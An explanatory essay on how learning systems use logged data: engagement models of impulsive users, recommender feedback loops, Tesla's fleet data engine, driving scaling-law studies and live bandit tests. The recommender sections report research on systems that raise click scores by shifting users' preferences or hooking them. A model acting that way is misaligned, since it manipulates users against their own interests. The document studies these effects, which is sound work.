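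Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and treats the deliberate side's judgement as what the user really wants. The user reads one post after another. After each post, the deliberate side remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, less W, the value of doing something else with the time. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing and still cost W each. But each post also appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and then the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. On average,

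posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts harder to put down, with q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1.

| Impulsive pull (p) | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
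| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where engagement doubles and then the user abruptly quits. If it maximises session length, it settles at the point where the user gains nothing. It could also have reached 10 posts per session by raising q to 0.9 with p at 0, which would have given the user a benefit of 10. Swapping the values of p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so the platform can't tell from session lengths, however many it logs, whether people stay because they are interested or because they are hooked.

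Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this model, maximising engagement is close to best for users if no content has much impulsive pull and all content is about equally valuable. But engagement can mislead even without impulsive pull, for example when a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching although a single short one would have been enough.

Users' freedom to leave keeps them from ending up worse off than they would be without the platform, but an engagement-maximising platform can still take away all the benefit above that level. Leaving is more useful as a signal than as protection. People with better things to do quit sooner, so longer sessions combined with fewer active users are a warning sign. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying users and inserting breaks to see who leaves. Their model assumes that users don't change and can accurately judge what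 a visit is worth to them, but someone who has formed a habit might stay even when the benefit is negative.

Surveys produce far less data than logs, and ratings can also mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that people's valuations mix what they want with what helps them get it, and that even slight confusion between the two can badly misdirect a system that learns from them. For example, a person might rate a page of search results highly because it led to a good repair video, and the system might learn to show more search results.

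### When the system shapes its own data

A recommender's logs partly reflect its own choices about what to show, a problem researchers call algorithmic confounding. Suppose two articles each draw clicks from 5% of the people who see them, but one had a lucky start, so the site shows it to 90% of visitors and the other to the remaining 10%. After 1,000 visits the first has about 45 clicks and the second has 5. A model that learns from click counts will keep favouring the first article, and after 100,000 visits the counts are about 4,500 and 500. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the error, though dividing clicks by the number of showings would in this example.

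*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated a range of recommenders with this problem and found that users' behaviour became more alike without a corresponding gain in utility. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could calculate their utility, which a real platform cannot do.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses a mathematical model in which users' interests change over time to study when those interests become extreme. A recommender that predicts users perfectly often makes their interests extreme quickly, so the accuracy that reduces regret can also speed up the drift. The best remedies in the model were continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least linearly.

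A learner may also benefit from changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender could raise its score by making better predictions, but also by changing who uses the system or what they like. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that changing the training method can make the learner start acting on it.

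Suppose that a user clicks on news 10% of the time and on angry posts 8% of the time. After seeing one angry post, the user clicks on later ones 15% of the time. A program that maximises the next click shows news. Over ten visits, news gets 1 click on average and angry posts get 1.43, so a program that maximises the ten-visit total shows angry posts. Even if the program maximises only the next click, a company that chooses between versions by their long-run engagement could select one that changes people.

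*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trained simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. It then scored the recommendations against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
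| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty looks better when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. That score was 1.28 when the researchers used estimated preferences instead of the simulated users' actual ones, so the estimate understated the damage.

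These simulations show that such loops can arise, but their size depends on how the researchers modeled the users. Real people have friends, jobs and other apps, which may pull their interests back from an extreme or push them further toward it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* assumes that users and items are independent of each other, which leaves out most of those influences. The paper also notes that interests can't be observed directly, so studying the drift in practice requires a good measure of them. Clicks alone would be a poor measure, because a recommender changes what people click on by changing what it shows them.

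## How a driving fleet's data engine works, as engineers describe it

A recommender feed learns from how users respond to what it shows them. Tesla's engineers have more control because they choose which moments of driving to collect, and their data engine is mostly a method for making that choice. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Tesla's own staff, chiefly Elluswamy and Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI work before him. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reported that Karpathy outlined the data engine's cycle at a company event in April 2019.

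He gave a much fuller account in June 2021, after a project that let Tesla sell cars without radar, using cameras to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles. At a company event later that year, transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*, Elluswamy described one of the project's failures, in which a truck dumped snow across the camera's view and the network lost track of the car in front.

### Finding more of the same

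Elluswamy blamed a lack of training data from such conditions, so Tesla asked its fleet for similar clips. A car with eight cameras produces far more video than is practical to upload, so the search has to run in the car. Engineers send out triggers, small programs that save a clip when certain conditions hold. Some triggers detect contradictions, such as conflicting camera and radar readings of an object. The snow case could set one off, because radar works well in bad weather and would still detect the car ahead. Other triggers detect particular situations, such as the entrance to a tunnel or a car with things on its roof. The newsletter Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reported 221 triggers. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported that they took four months to develop.

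People thought of these triggers one by one. When an audience member asked whether software could write them, Karpathy answered that general triggers would not correctly represent the ways the network fails, and that a person has to intuit that tunnels are a problem. So a fleet ten times larger will return ten times as many clips of falling snow, but it will expose a new kind of failure only if an existing trigger or a driver's takeover catches it.

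### How a trigger works inside the car

The most detailed description of a trigger is in a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019 and received in Europe in May 2025. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, starts from the problem that a car cannot search for tyres lying in the road if its network has never learned to recognise them. His solution uses the network's inner layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers describing shapes and textures before the last layers name any objects. Engineers take perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of tyres, run them through the network and train a small classifier on the numbers from one inner layer. In its simplest form, the classifier computes

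score = w·f + b

where f is the list of numbers, w a list of weights and b a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images, along with facts such as its speed, its steering angle and whether the automated driving was on.

The car's computer has already calculated f to drive, so the extra calculation is small. A car might hold 100 classifiers and run 30 or 40 at a time. Engineers can send out a new classifier without changing the driving software, and Karpathy writes that one for cobblestones could start gathering pictures within minutes. To keep uploads manageable, a car might send at most one clip per trigger every 30 minutes, or collect tunnel clips only at dawn and dusk. It can collect clips while a person is driving and just after the driver switches the automation off.

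A classifier trained on so few pictures makes many mistakes, which matter more when the target is rare. Suppose a tyre appears in one image in 100,000, and the classifier catches 90% of tyres but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other images. Out of 10 million images, it uploads 90 with tyres and about 1,000 without, so people have to throw out more than nine uploads in ten. A higher threshold would reduce the false uploads, but it would also drop the half-buried and oddly lit tyres that are most useful for training the network. Karpathy proposes that once several cars have reported something at one spot, the server could ask every passing car to upload images regardless of its own classifier's output. This would add angles that the first hundred pictures lacked.

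A patent sets out what an inventor wants to protect, and much of this one describes what a system may do "in some embodiments". It is good evidence of how Tesla's engineers thought about the problem, but weaker evidence of what runs in customers' cars today.

### Labelling with hindsight

Clips need labels before a network can learn from them. Karpathy said in *Tesla AI day 2021* that Tesla first used an outside contractor, whose work was slow and "not amazing" in quality, and then built up a labelling staff of more than a thousand. These labellers at first drew outlines on single images. Later they marked each object once in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and software projected the mark into all eight camera views.

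Even a thousand people could not keep up, so Tesla automated much of the work. Clips of 45 seconds to a minute go to the company's servers, which run networks too large and slow for a car. The car must estimate a vehicle's speed from past frames, but the servers have the whole clip and can also use the frames that follow. Elluswamy called this hindsight a way to "cheat". In the snow case, the car ahead is visible before and after the cloud of snow, so the software can join the two tracks and fill in where the car must have been while it was hidden. Training on that label teaches the network to keep predicting a car that is briefly out of view.

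Elluswamy said that Tesla labelled 10,000 such clips within a week, which would have taken people several months, and did the same for about 200 conditions. At 10,000 clips each, that would make 2 million. Milan Kovac, another Tesla engineer, put the total for the whole radar project at 2.5 million clips. Karpathy said the finished dataset had 1 million ten-second clips with 6 billion labelled objects. The engineers may have discarded more than half of what they labelled, or the speakers may have counted different things.

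### Retraining, shadow mode and the recount

In 2021 all of Tesla's recognition tasks shared one large network, with separate branches for tasks such as recognizing vehicles, traffic lights and lane lines. Tesla retrained the whole network only occasionally. In between, engineers could retrain one branch, for instance on the snow clips, without having to recheck traffic light recognition. Kovac said the team ran more than a million evaluations a week on proposed changes, using over 3,000 of the computers that Tesla fits in its cars.

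The new network then ran in customers' cars in shadow mode, where software compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. According to Dynamically Typed, engineers responded to each disagreement by adjusting the triggers, turning wrong predictions into tests, adding similar examples to the dataset and retraining. They repeated this loop seven times before the release. Shadow mode suited this case unusually well because radar measured distance and speed independently. For a decision such as when to pull out at a junction, the only comparison is with the driver, who may be wrong.

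Elluswamy showed a video as proof that the snow problem was gone, but gave no count of errors before and after. Tesla gave more detail about a different failure in 2022. *Notes from Tesla's AI Day* (Touretzky, 2022) describes a car stopped at the entrance to a junction. The driving software, running in shadow mode, would have slowed to yield to it. The driver saw that the car was empty and drove past, and this disagreement between driver and software became possible training data.

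Kate Park, a Tesla engineer, told the audience that day that her team had found 126 clips of awkwardly parked cars at turns and kept them as a test. They then collected 13,900 clips that the network had got wrong, corrected the labels and retrained the same network, which now classified the car as parked. The team had made five updates that year to the part that judges vehicle movement, and she said its accuracy rose each time.

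If the new network gets all 126 test clips right, its true error rate on such scenes could still be as high as about 2.4%. The test also doesn't measure how often parked cars hold up drivers per million miles, which is what matters to customers. A 2021 blog post by NVIDIA, which supplied Tesla's training computers, describes running the network through its training scenarios until it makes no mistakes. A perfect score on training scenarios would be even weaker evidence, because a network can learn to handle the clips it trained on and still fail on new ones.

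### What version 12 changed

Until version 12, Tesla used fleet data mainly to train the software's perception, though it had begun to use learning in planning too. In one parking problem that Elluswamy showed in 2021, a search guided by a neural network examined 288 possibilities, compared with 400,000 for a search guided by straight-line distance. He planned to train that network partly on drivers' interventions. At a 2023 demonstration of version 12, he said that version 11 had code specifically for roundabouts and the new version had none, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream*.

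The move to a single end-to-end network made labels easy to collect. The old system needed a person or a program to mark an empty car at a junction as parked. Now the driver's steering and speed while passing that car serve as the label, and every car in the fleet records them. But the recordings include drivers' bad habits, such as those at stop signs, so engineers also had to choose which drivers to imitate.

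Errors became harder to diagnose with end-to-end networks. When version 11 hesitated at an empty car, engineers could check whether the vision network had labeled it parked, and if it had, the fault was in the planning code. In an end-to-end network, engineers can't trace the error to a single wrong label, so the natural fix is to add clips of people handling the same scene well and hope that the network generalizes. Tesla has built tools to recover some of the lost visibility. Teslarati describes one that reconstructs a 3D scene in milliseconds so that engineers can inspect how the network interpreted its surroundings.

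### Simulation and reinforcement learning

Tesla already relied on simulation in 2021. Elluswamy said that it had supplied 300 million images for training, and listed three uses for it:

- scenes too rare to collect, such as a couple and their dog running along a motorway;
- scenes too crowded to label, such as hundreds of people crossing a road;
- closed-loop driving, for which he saw hardly any other reliable source.

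Engineers also rebuilt real failures as simulated scenes and ran new software in them. This is a better test than replaying the old video because the scene responds if the new software brakes earlier or changes lanes.

By 2025 a neural network was generating the scenes. Sawyer Merritt, who posts about Tesla on X, shared a summary of a talk Elluswamy gave that October. It describes a simulator that produces video for all eight cameras at once and lets engineers add a pedestrian or have another car cut in. Tesla uses it for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Elluswamy reportedly called evaluation the hardest challenge because models can do well in offline tests but fail on the road, as the theory of imitation learning predicts.

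Reinforcement learning in such a simulator addresses the drift that affects software trained by imitation, because the software can get into the positions its own errors create and practise getting out of them. It also requires engineers to write down a reward. For the empty car at the junction, the reward might subtract points for a collision and fewer points for needless waiting, and the ratio between the two would determine whether the car edges past or stays put. Choosing that ratio is like choosing a company's weights for likes and blocks, and it can go wrong in the same ways. The simulator presumably learned from recorded driving, so it is also likely to be least accurate in crashes and near misses, which are rarest in the recordings.

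### How other companies collect

Motional, an American robotaxi developer, searches its data after the drive. On its website, Motional describes a tool that lets engineers query a database of drive logs, for example for objects later identified as pedestrians that the car could barely see. If the software failed to detect the person, the clip goes to human annotators. If it detected the person but predicted the movement wrongly, a powerful offline system labels the clip automatically. The query can run again on each day's driving until there are enough examples to retrain. Motional's engineers can run new searches on old drives, whereas a new trigger at Tesla finds only what happens after it reaches the cars.

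Waymo has worked on much the same techniques. At the conference where Karpathy spoke in 2021, its researchers gave talks on recognising objects offboard, after the drive, and on using data and simulation efficiently, according to Waymo (2021). Waymo also relies heavily on simulation. Drago Anguelov, its head of research, said in an undated talk hosted by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, that Waymo had driven 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. He discusses the search for rare examples in Weights & Biases' *Robustness, Safety, and Scalability at Waymo*, which links to a 2022 method that changes how much each example counts in training. Such a method gets more out of the rare clips a company already has, which makes sense for a fleet much smaller than Tesla's.

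The smallest fleets have to choose their roads instead. Collin Otis of Kodiak, which automates lorries and military and industrial vehicles, told the MLOps Community that his company had 36 vehicles driving about a million autonomous miles a year. They would encounter an event that occurs once in 100,000 miles about ten times a year, so collecting 10,000 examples, as Tesla did for falling snow, would take a thousand years. Sticking to motorways and industrial sites reduces the number of such events they need to handle. Wayve relies on varied data. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Wayve, says that training on data from several countries, vehicle types and sets of sensors lets Wayve's software adapt to a new place in weeks, though as an investor Sequoia is not a neutral source.

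Tesla is losing one of its distinctive sources of data, driver takeovers. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that its robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver, according to the page for his June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Those cars record no takeovers, so Tesla's engineers must find the cars' mistakes in other ways, as Waymo's engineers do.

### What the engineers leave out

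The engineers' accounts of the mechanism are credible because Tesla's talks, its patent and Motional's description agree on the main steps, and the speakers were addressing people who might have built similar systems. Their accounts of results are much less reliable. Musk opened the 2021 event by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* pointed out that he had long had a strong incentive to exaggerate. Details also change when other people report them. Touretzky wrote that Tesla had trained its lane model on 5 million hours of manually labelled video, but the speaker had said that automatic labelling could replace 5 million hours of manual work.

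Several basic quantities are missing from these accounts:

- The share of fleet driving that ends up in training. One million ten-second clips come to about 2,800 hours. Tesla's fleet now drives some 4.4 million hours a day, by Elluswamy's figure of 500 years, so the whole radar dataset equals less than a minute of it. The current share could be much larger or smaller.
- The split between customers' cars and the company's own. Elluswamy said that clips come from both, and Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* confirms that company vehicles gather camera data for development.
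- The amount of human correction behind the automatic labels, which Karpathy did not give, as TechTalks noted.
- How Tesla decides that a driver is worth imitating, and what its reinforcement learning rewards.
- How often the cycle fails. The speakers described designs they had abandoned, but their examples of collecting more data all end with the problem fixed. Without the other cases, nobody outside can work out how many clips a typical fix takes, or whether later fixes take more.

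## How much more logged data improves models offline

Tesla's engineers described individual fixes, whereas offline studies measure how a model's error changes with the amount of data. Researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger portions of a recorded dataset, then measure each version's error on recordings it hasn't seen. The results often fit a power law:

error = E + B/D^c

Here D is the amount of data, B is a constant, c is the exponent, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Some researchers leave E out. The exponent determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error. If E is zero, halving the error takes four times as much data when c is 0.5 and 32 times as much when c is 0.2.

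### Forty times the data for half the error

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end network on six datasets of human driving, ranging from 10,000 clips to about 4 million, or 30,000 hours. They compared the path the network predicted for the next six seconds with the human driver's. Most of the team came from the Chinese car maker Li Auto and CASIA, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

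This open-loop error fell in proportion to D^(−0.188), where D is the amount of data. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data (2^(1/0.188)).

A large fleet can collect that much data for a while. Forty times 30,000 hours is 1.2 million hours, and at Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day, Tesla's cars cover that in under seven hours. A second halving would take 11 days of all the fleet's driving, and a third would take more than a year. These estimates extend the curve far beyond the 4 million clips that Zheng and colleagues tested, and they ignore the cost of uploading the recordings and training on them.

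Extending such curves is risky. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a simple network to turn front-camera images into a three-second path, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours and checked the predictions against the larger datasets. The curve predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach the error it actually reached at 8,192. The prediction was 2,789 hours for turns and 10,000 for lane changes, the only case where it was too high.

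Refitting the curve to all the data implied that cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. The hours needed rise so steeply because E, the error with unlimited data, is only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours in this fit. According to the fit, then, no amount of data would cut the error by 10%.

But E depends on the model as well as the problem. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their 11.2-million-parameter image network with one of 24.3 million, they reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data. The smaller network was too small to use more recordings, so its curve alone would have made them look nearly useless. Yahoo's learner without user features had levelled off for a similar reason.

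### Growing the model and the data together

Waymo's researchers varied both in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Their models receive the positions and movements of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no images. They predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

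They trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute to find the best split between model size and number of training examples at each level. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide compute, not how fast the error falls.

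At the best split, the models' prediction loss fell as a power law in compute, and adding a constant made the fit much better. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know what the constant represents. Part of it may be real unpredictability, since no model can be certain whether a cyclist will turn left or right. But they mainly suspect their limited dataset, the overlap between training examples taken from the same 30-second clips, and their sparse description of each scene, all of which a company could improve.

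All 447,000 hours came from human driving, so the curves measure only the value of recording more of it. They leave out situations created by the software's own errors, which are the most useful to record according to imitation theory. The curves therefore probably understate what a company could learn from a fleet that already uses its software.

Another Waymo experiment is relevant to robotaxis, which have no human driver to copy. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users around the Waymo car, then tested them on predicting the car's own path. The models did reasonably well, and every 10 miles of data on other road users were as useful as 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own cars made all the recordings, so footage from elsewhere could be less useful.

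### When the model has to drive

Closed-loop tests are less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in 3D, so that the camera images changed as the model drove, and scored the driving on five measures. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Rule-following improved unevenly, which they attribute to weaknesses of imitation such as causal confusion. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. They argue that once the model's path is close to a human's, a slightly better match rarely prevents a collision, so the remaining danger lies in unusual situations.

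Naumann and colleagues measured how far their models drove on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic before leaving the road. The distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither a larger planning network nor training images altered to look more like the simulator helped. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to drift into positions the recordings don't cover, and suggest DAgger as a remedy. Their network was deliberately simple and left an almost empty motorway about every kilometre, so its plateau isn't a good guide to where a commercial system would level off.

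In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation models on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset and found that gains in simulated driving flattened after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's internal activations, where it predicted nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous car too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the path it planned usually became safer.

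The models also drove worse when other cars were removed from scenes, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on traffic in ways that good driving doesn't. A model that practiced in the simulator through reinforcement learning, with no more than 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions than the imitation models did even with additional recordings.

Baniodeh and colleagues got a better result when they ran their models through 30-second simulated scenes. They first adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, then counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell roughly as a power law in training compute, again with a constant term.

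| Study | Most data | Simulated test | Where the gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Progress close to a human's, no collisions | Kept improving, with signs of a floor |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Five separate scores | Safety and comfort, at about 1,500 to 5,000 hours |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Distance before leaving the road | 256 hours |
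| Jeon and colleagues | About 200 hours | Collisions, leaving the road, progress to the goal | About 50 hours |

The plateaus differ about a hundredfold, so they can't mark a general point at which driving data stops being useful. Each plateau depends on the model and the test.

### Why Waymo and Li Auto disagree

Baniodeh and colleagues note that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results. They explain that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas their own changed only the scale. That difference can't explain the Li Auto result, because Zheng and colleagues also used one design and changed only the amount of data.

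However, the Li Auto team increased only the data, while each step up in Waymo's compute also brought a larger model. Some of Waymo's closed-loop gain may therefore come from model size, and Li Auto's fixed-size network may have been too small to keep improving with more data.

The definition of failure probably matters more. Two of Waymo's three criteria are departures from the human driver's progress, which is close to what imitation trains a model to match. Suppose a small model fails 100 scenes, 70 for progress and 30 for collisions. If a larger model fails only 30 for progress but still 30 for collisions, total failures fall from 100 to 60 with no gain in safety. Baniodeh and colleagues report only the combined count, so collisions could have plateaued in their study. Li Auto's closest measures to progress, efficiency and navigation, also kept improving. The two studies may therefore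 agree about progress, but only Li Auto's scored safety separately.

The tests also differed in their inputs. Waymo's models received a clean list of objects, while Li Auto's had to interpret camera and lidar data from reconstructed scenes that may have looked slightly wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully match their closed-loop test to their open-loop one. Nobody has scored either company's models by the other's method, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

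Later papers make these studies appear to agree more than they do. Baniodeh and colleagues say the Li Auto study found a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, although its abstract says that the closed-loop results did not follow one. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says the NVIDIA study found steady closed-loop gains, although the distance driven stopped growing at 256 hours of training data. *DriveVLA-W0* also argues that imitation uses too little of the information in each recording, because the driver's actions are the only target, and that training a network to predict how the scene will develop makes extra data more valuable.

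### Choosing the clips

Zheng and colleagues also changed the mix of clips while keeping the total at 2 million. They added clips for two of their 23 scenario types on which the model did badly. For moving from a side road onto a main highway, they raised the number of clips from 643 to 1,485, and open-loop error on such scenes fell by 16.9%. For a type of lane change, they raised it from 4,972 to 7,218, and error fell by 9.7%. The paper calls both steps a doubling, though the increases were 131% and 45%. Raising the counts to about four times their original level cut the error by 23 to 33%.

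These gains come to about 13 to 17% per doubling of the relevant clips, only a little better than the 12% from doubling everything, but selecting clips takes far fewer of them. To get 1,485 highway clips by collecting more of everything, the team would have needed about 2.6 million additional clips of all kinds. By selecting highway clips, it needed 842. This is the best offline support for the triggers that Tesla's engineers send to cars, although it covers two scenario types and only open-loop error. The paper gives no results for the scenarios that lost clips to make room.

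Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automated the choice of which clips to add. Their method divides a dataset into groups, fits a curve for how each group's clips affect each measure of driving, and repeatedly adds clips from the group with the largest predicted gain. If more roundabout clips would still reduce collisions while more motorway clips would change nothing, it adds roundabout clips next. It outperformed a range of other selection methods with up to 80% less data, on a score that combines compliance with several driving rules. The 80% is the best case, so the typical saving is presumably smaller.

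Targeting only helps with situations that someone has thought to look for, while more data can also help with others. Zheng and colleagues removed every clip of two scenario types from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. After training on 50,000 clips, the model was clearly worse at these than at similar manoeuvres. By 2 million clips, most of that gap had closed, and the model handled the highway obstacles better than some manoeuvres that were in its training data. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to combine fast driving and slow steering around obstacles, which it had learned separately.

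### What more clicks add

Recommender engineers need large logs partly because clicks are rare. If one showing in 2,000 gets a click, a million showings of an ad produce about 500 clicks, and chance alone typically moves that count by 4 or 5%.

The choice of model matters too. Facebook already had over 750 million daily users when its engineers wrote *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). They combined decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The combination outperformed either method alone by more than 3%, which the paper considers significant for the whole system. According to *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), even a 0.1% cut in loss typically improves a company's headline metrics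 by more than 0.5%. The same paper trains small models on small datasets and extrapolates to predict whether a new feature would help at full scale.

Researchers disagree about whether recommenders improve with data as predictably as language models do. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender, which produces recommendations much as a language model produces text, built on the language model Qwen3. The report fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.33 for model size and 0.19 for data, compared with about 0.28 for data in language models. Halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about 38 times the data at an exponent of 0.19 and about 12 times at 0.28.

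Counterintuitively, the lower exponent means that data should grow faster than model size as the compute budget increases. Each extra log entry helps less, so it takes many more of them to keep up with the gains from a larger model. If compute is proportional to model size times data, these exponents imply that a tenfold increase in compute should go toward about 4.3 times the data and 2.3 times the model size, nearly the reverse of Waymo's split. OpenOneRec also found that very little of the loss was attributable to limited data to begin with, and attributes this to what Qwen3 had already learned from text. The paper describes its formula as an initial exploration.

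*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) says that no one had established such a law for recommenders, and attributes this to the logs. It argues that even the most advanced designs would struggle to improve predictably when trained on raw records of user behaviour, and proposes training on synthetic data instead. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because a model's loss can fall smoothly even on logs distorted by an earlier system's choices.

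*MTFM* (2026), from the Chinese delivery platform Meituan, supports the more optimistic view. Meituan's engineers tracked how well models of three sizes predicted which items users would both click and buy. Models of every size became more accurate with more training data, and the gap between the larger and smaller models widened. But the engineers measured this during continual training, in which new data keeps arriving, so a model that had seen more data had probably also seen more recent data.

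### When fresh data beats more data

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested the effect of freshness more directly, using a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks in chronological order. They trained a model on the first five days and divided the last two into 10, 50 or 100 slices. The model predicted the clicks in each slice and then trained on it, so its parameters were at most about five hours, one hour or half an hour old. A frozen copy made the same predictions without further training. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one, which is 50% for guessing.

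| Update interval | Updated model (AUC, %) | Frozen model (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

The gap between the updated and frozen models reflects both freshness and the updated models' extra training data. The updated models all trained on the same clicks, so the differences among them come only from freshness. Updating every 30 minutes instead of every five hours added 0.14 points, and most of that gain came from shortening the interval to one hour. These gains on a public dataset are small. ByteDance reported a far larger AUC improvement of 14 to 18% in a live test on one of its advertising models.

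ByteDance deletes what its models have learned about users and videos that have been inactive for a set period, because those entries seldom help with current predictions. Liu and colleagues also saw almost no loss of quality from saving copies of the model only once a day, even though a machine failure can then lose a day of recent data. In their example with 15 million daily users, one of 1,000 machines fails every ten days and loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 people.

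Frequent updates use computing and network capacity, so engineers look for ways to make them that need less of both. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) presents a method that runs the updates on the machines that serve the predictions. The paper projects, from measurements on up to 16 machines, that an update would take under 10 minutes on 48 machines.

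Recent data matters more than a large amount of data when the thing being predicted changes faster than a company can collect data about it. A video posted this morning has no history, and a year of logs from other videos only partly makes up for that. Liu and colleagues contrast this fast-changing data with images and language, whose patterns barely change over centuries.

Driving data is closer to image data, in that a clip of a car merging in heavy rain is probably about as useful after three years as after three days. If so, a fleet gains more from finding rare clips than from uploading common ones quickly. This is a guess, because none of the four driving studies varied the age of its recordings. Takeovers are the most likely exception, because each release makes different mistakes, and a driver's correction of last year's software may do little to help fix this year's.

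## Randomised tests of bandits and reinforcement learning in live recommenders

Offline curves measure how well a model predicts, but a company wants to know whether shipping it changes what users do. The earliest figure usually cited comes from Yahoo, where Li and colleagues replayed more than 33 million logged events and found that their LinUCB algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored who was reading. They never ran LinUCB on the live page.

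The size of a published gain depends on the baseline. Based on the click rates that Li and colleagues report for one week of data, LinUCB drew about 80% more clicks than random selection, but only 0.8% more than a bandit that sorted readers into five groups and learned each article's click rate separately for each group.

### Replacing the editors' order

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes the Decision Service, a general-purpose system that Microsoft used to test bandits on live traffic. On the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal, editors choose and rank a few dozen articles, and the service reorders them for each reader. It uses age, location and past clicks for logged-in readers, and only location for everyone else. It deploys a new model every five minutes and, to explore, picks at random a third of the time.

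MSN first ran A/B tests against the editors' own order, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Over two weeks, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% on a part of the page called the Slate and by 5.3% on another called the Panel. The Panel gets ten times the traffic, so if the two had similar click rates, the Panel gained about twice as many extra clicks. Visits per user and average visit length held steady or rose, which is some evidence that the service wasn't raising clicks just by showing clickbait. The advertisements beside the articles also did better, although the service didn't choose them. MSN made the service the default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

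Two smaller customers also gained. Complex, a publisher with only about 35,000 events a day, got a lift of more than 30% over its editors' choices, though the daily lift ranged from 7% to 112%. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for in-app ads, gained 18% over a bandit that ignored context. That bandit was otherwise built much like the new system, so the 18% estimates the gain from using context and is comparable to Yahoo's 12.5%.

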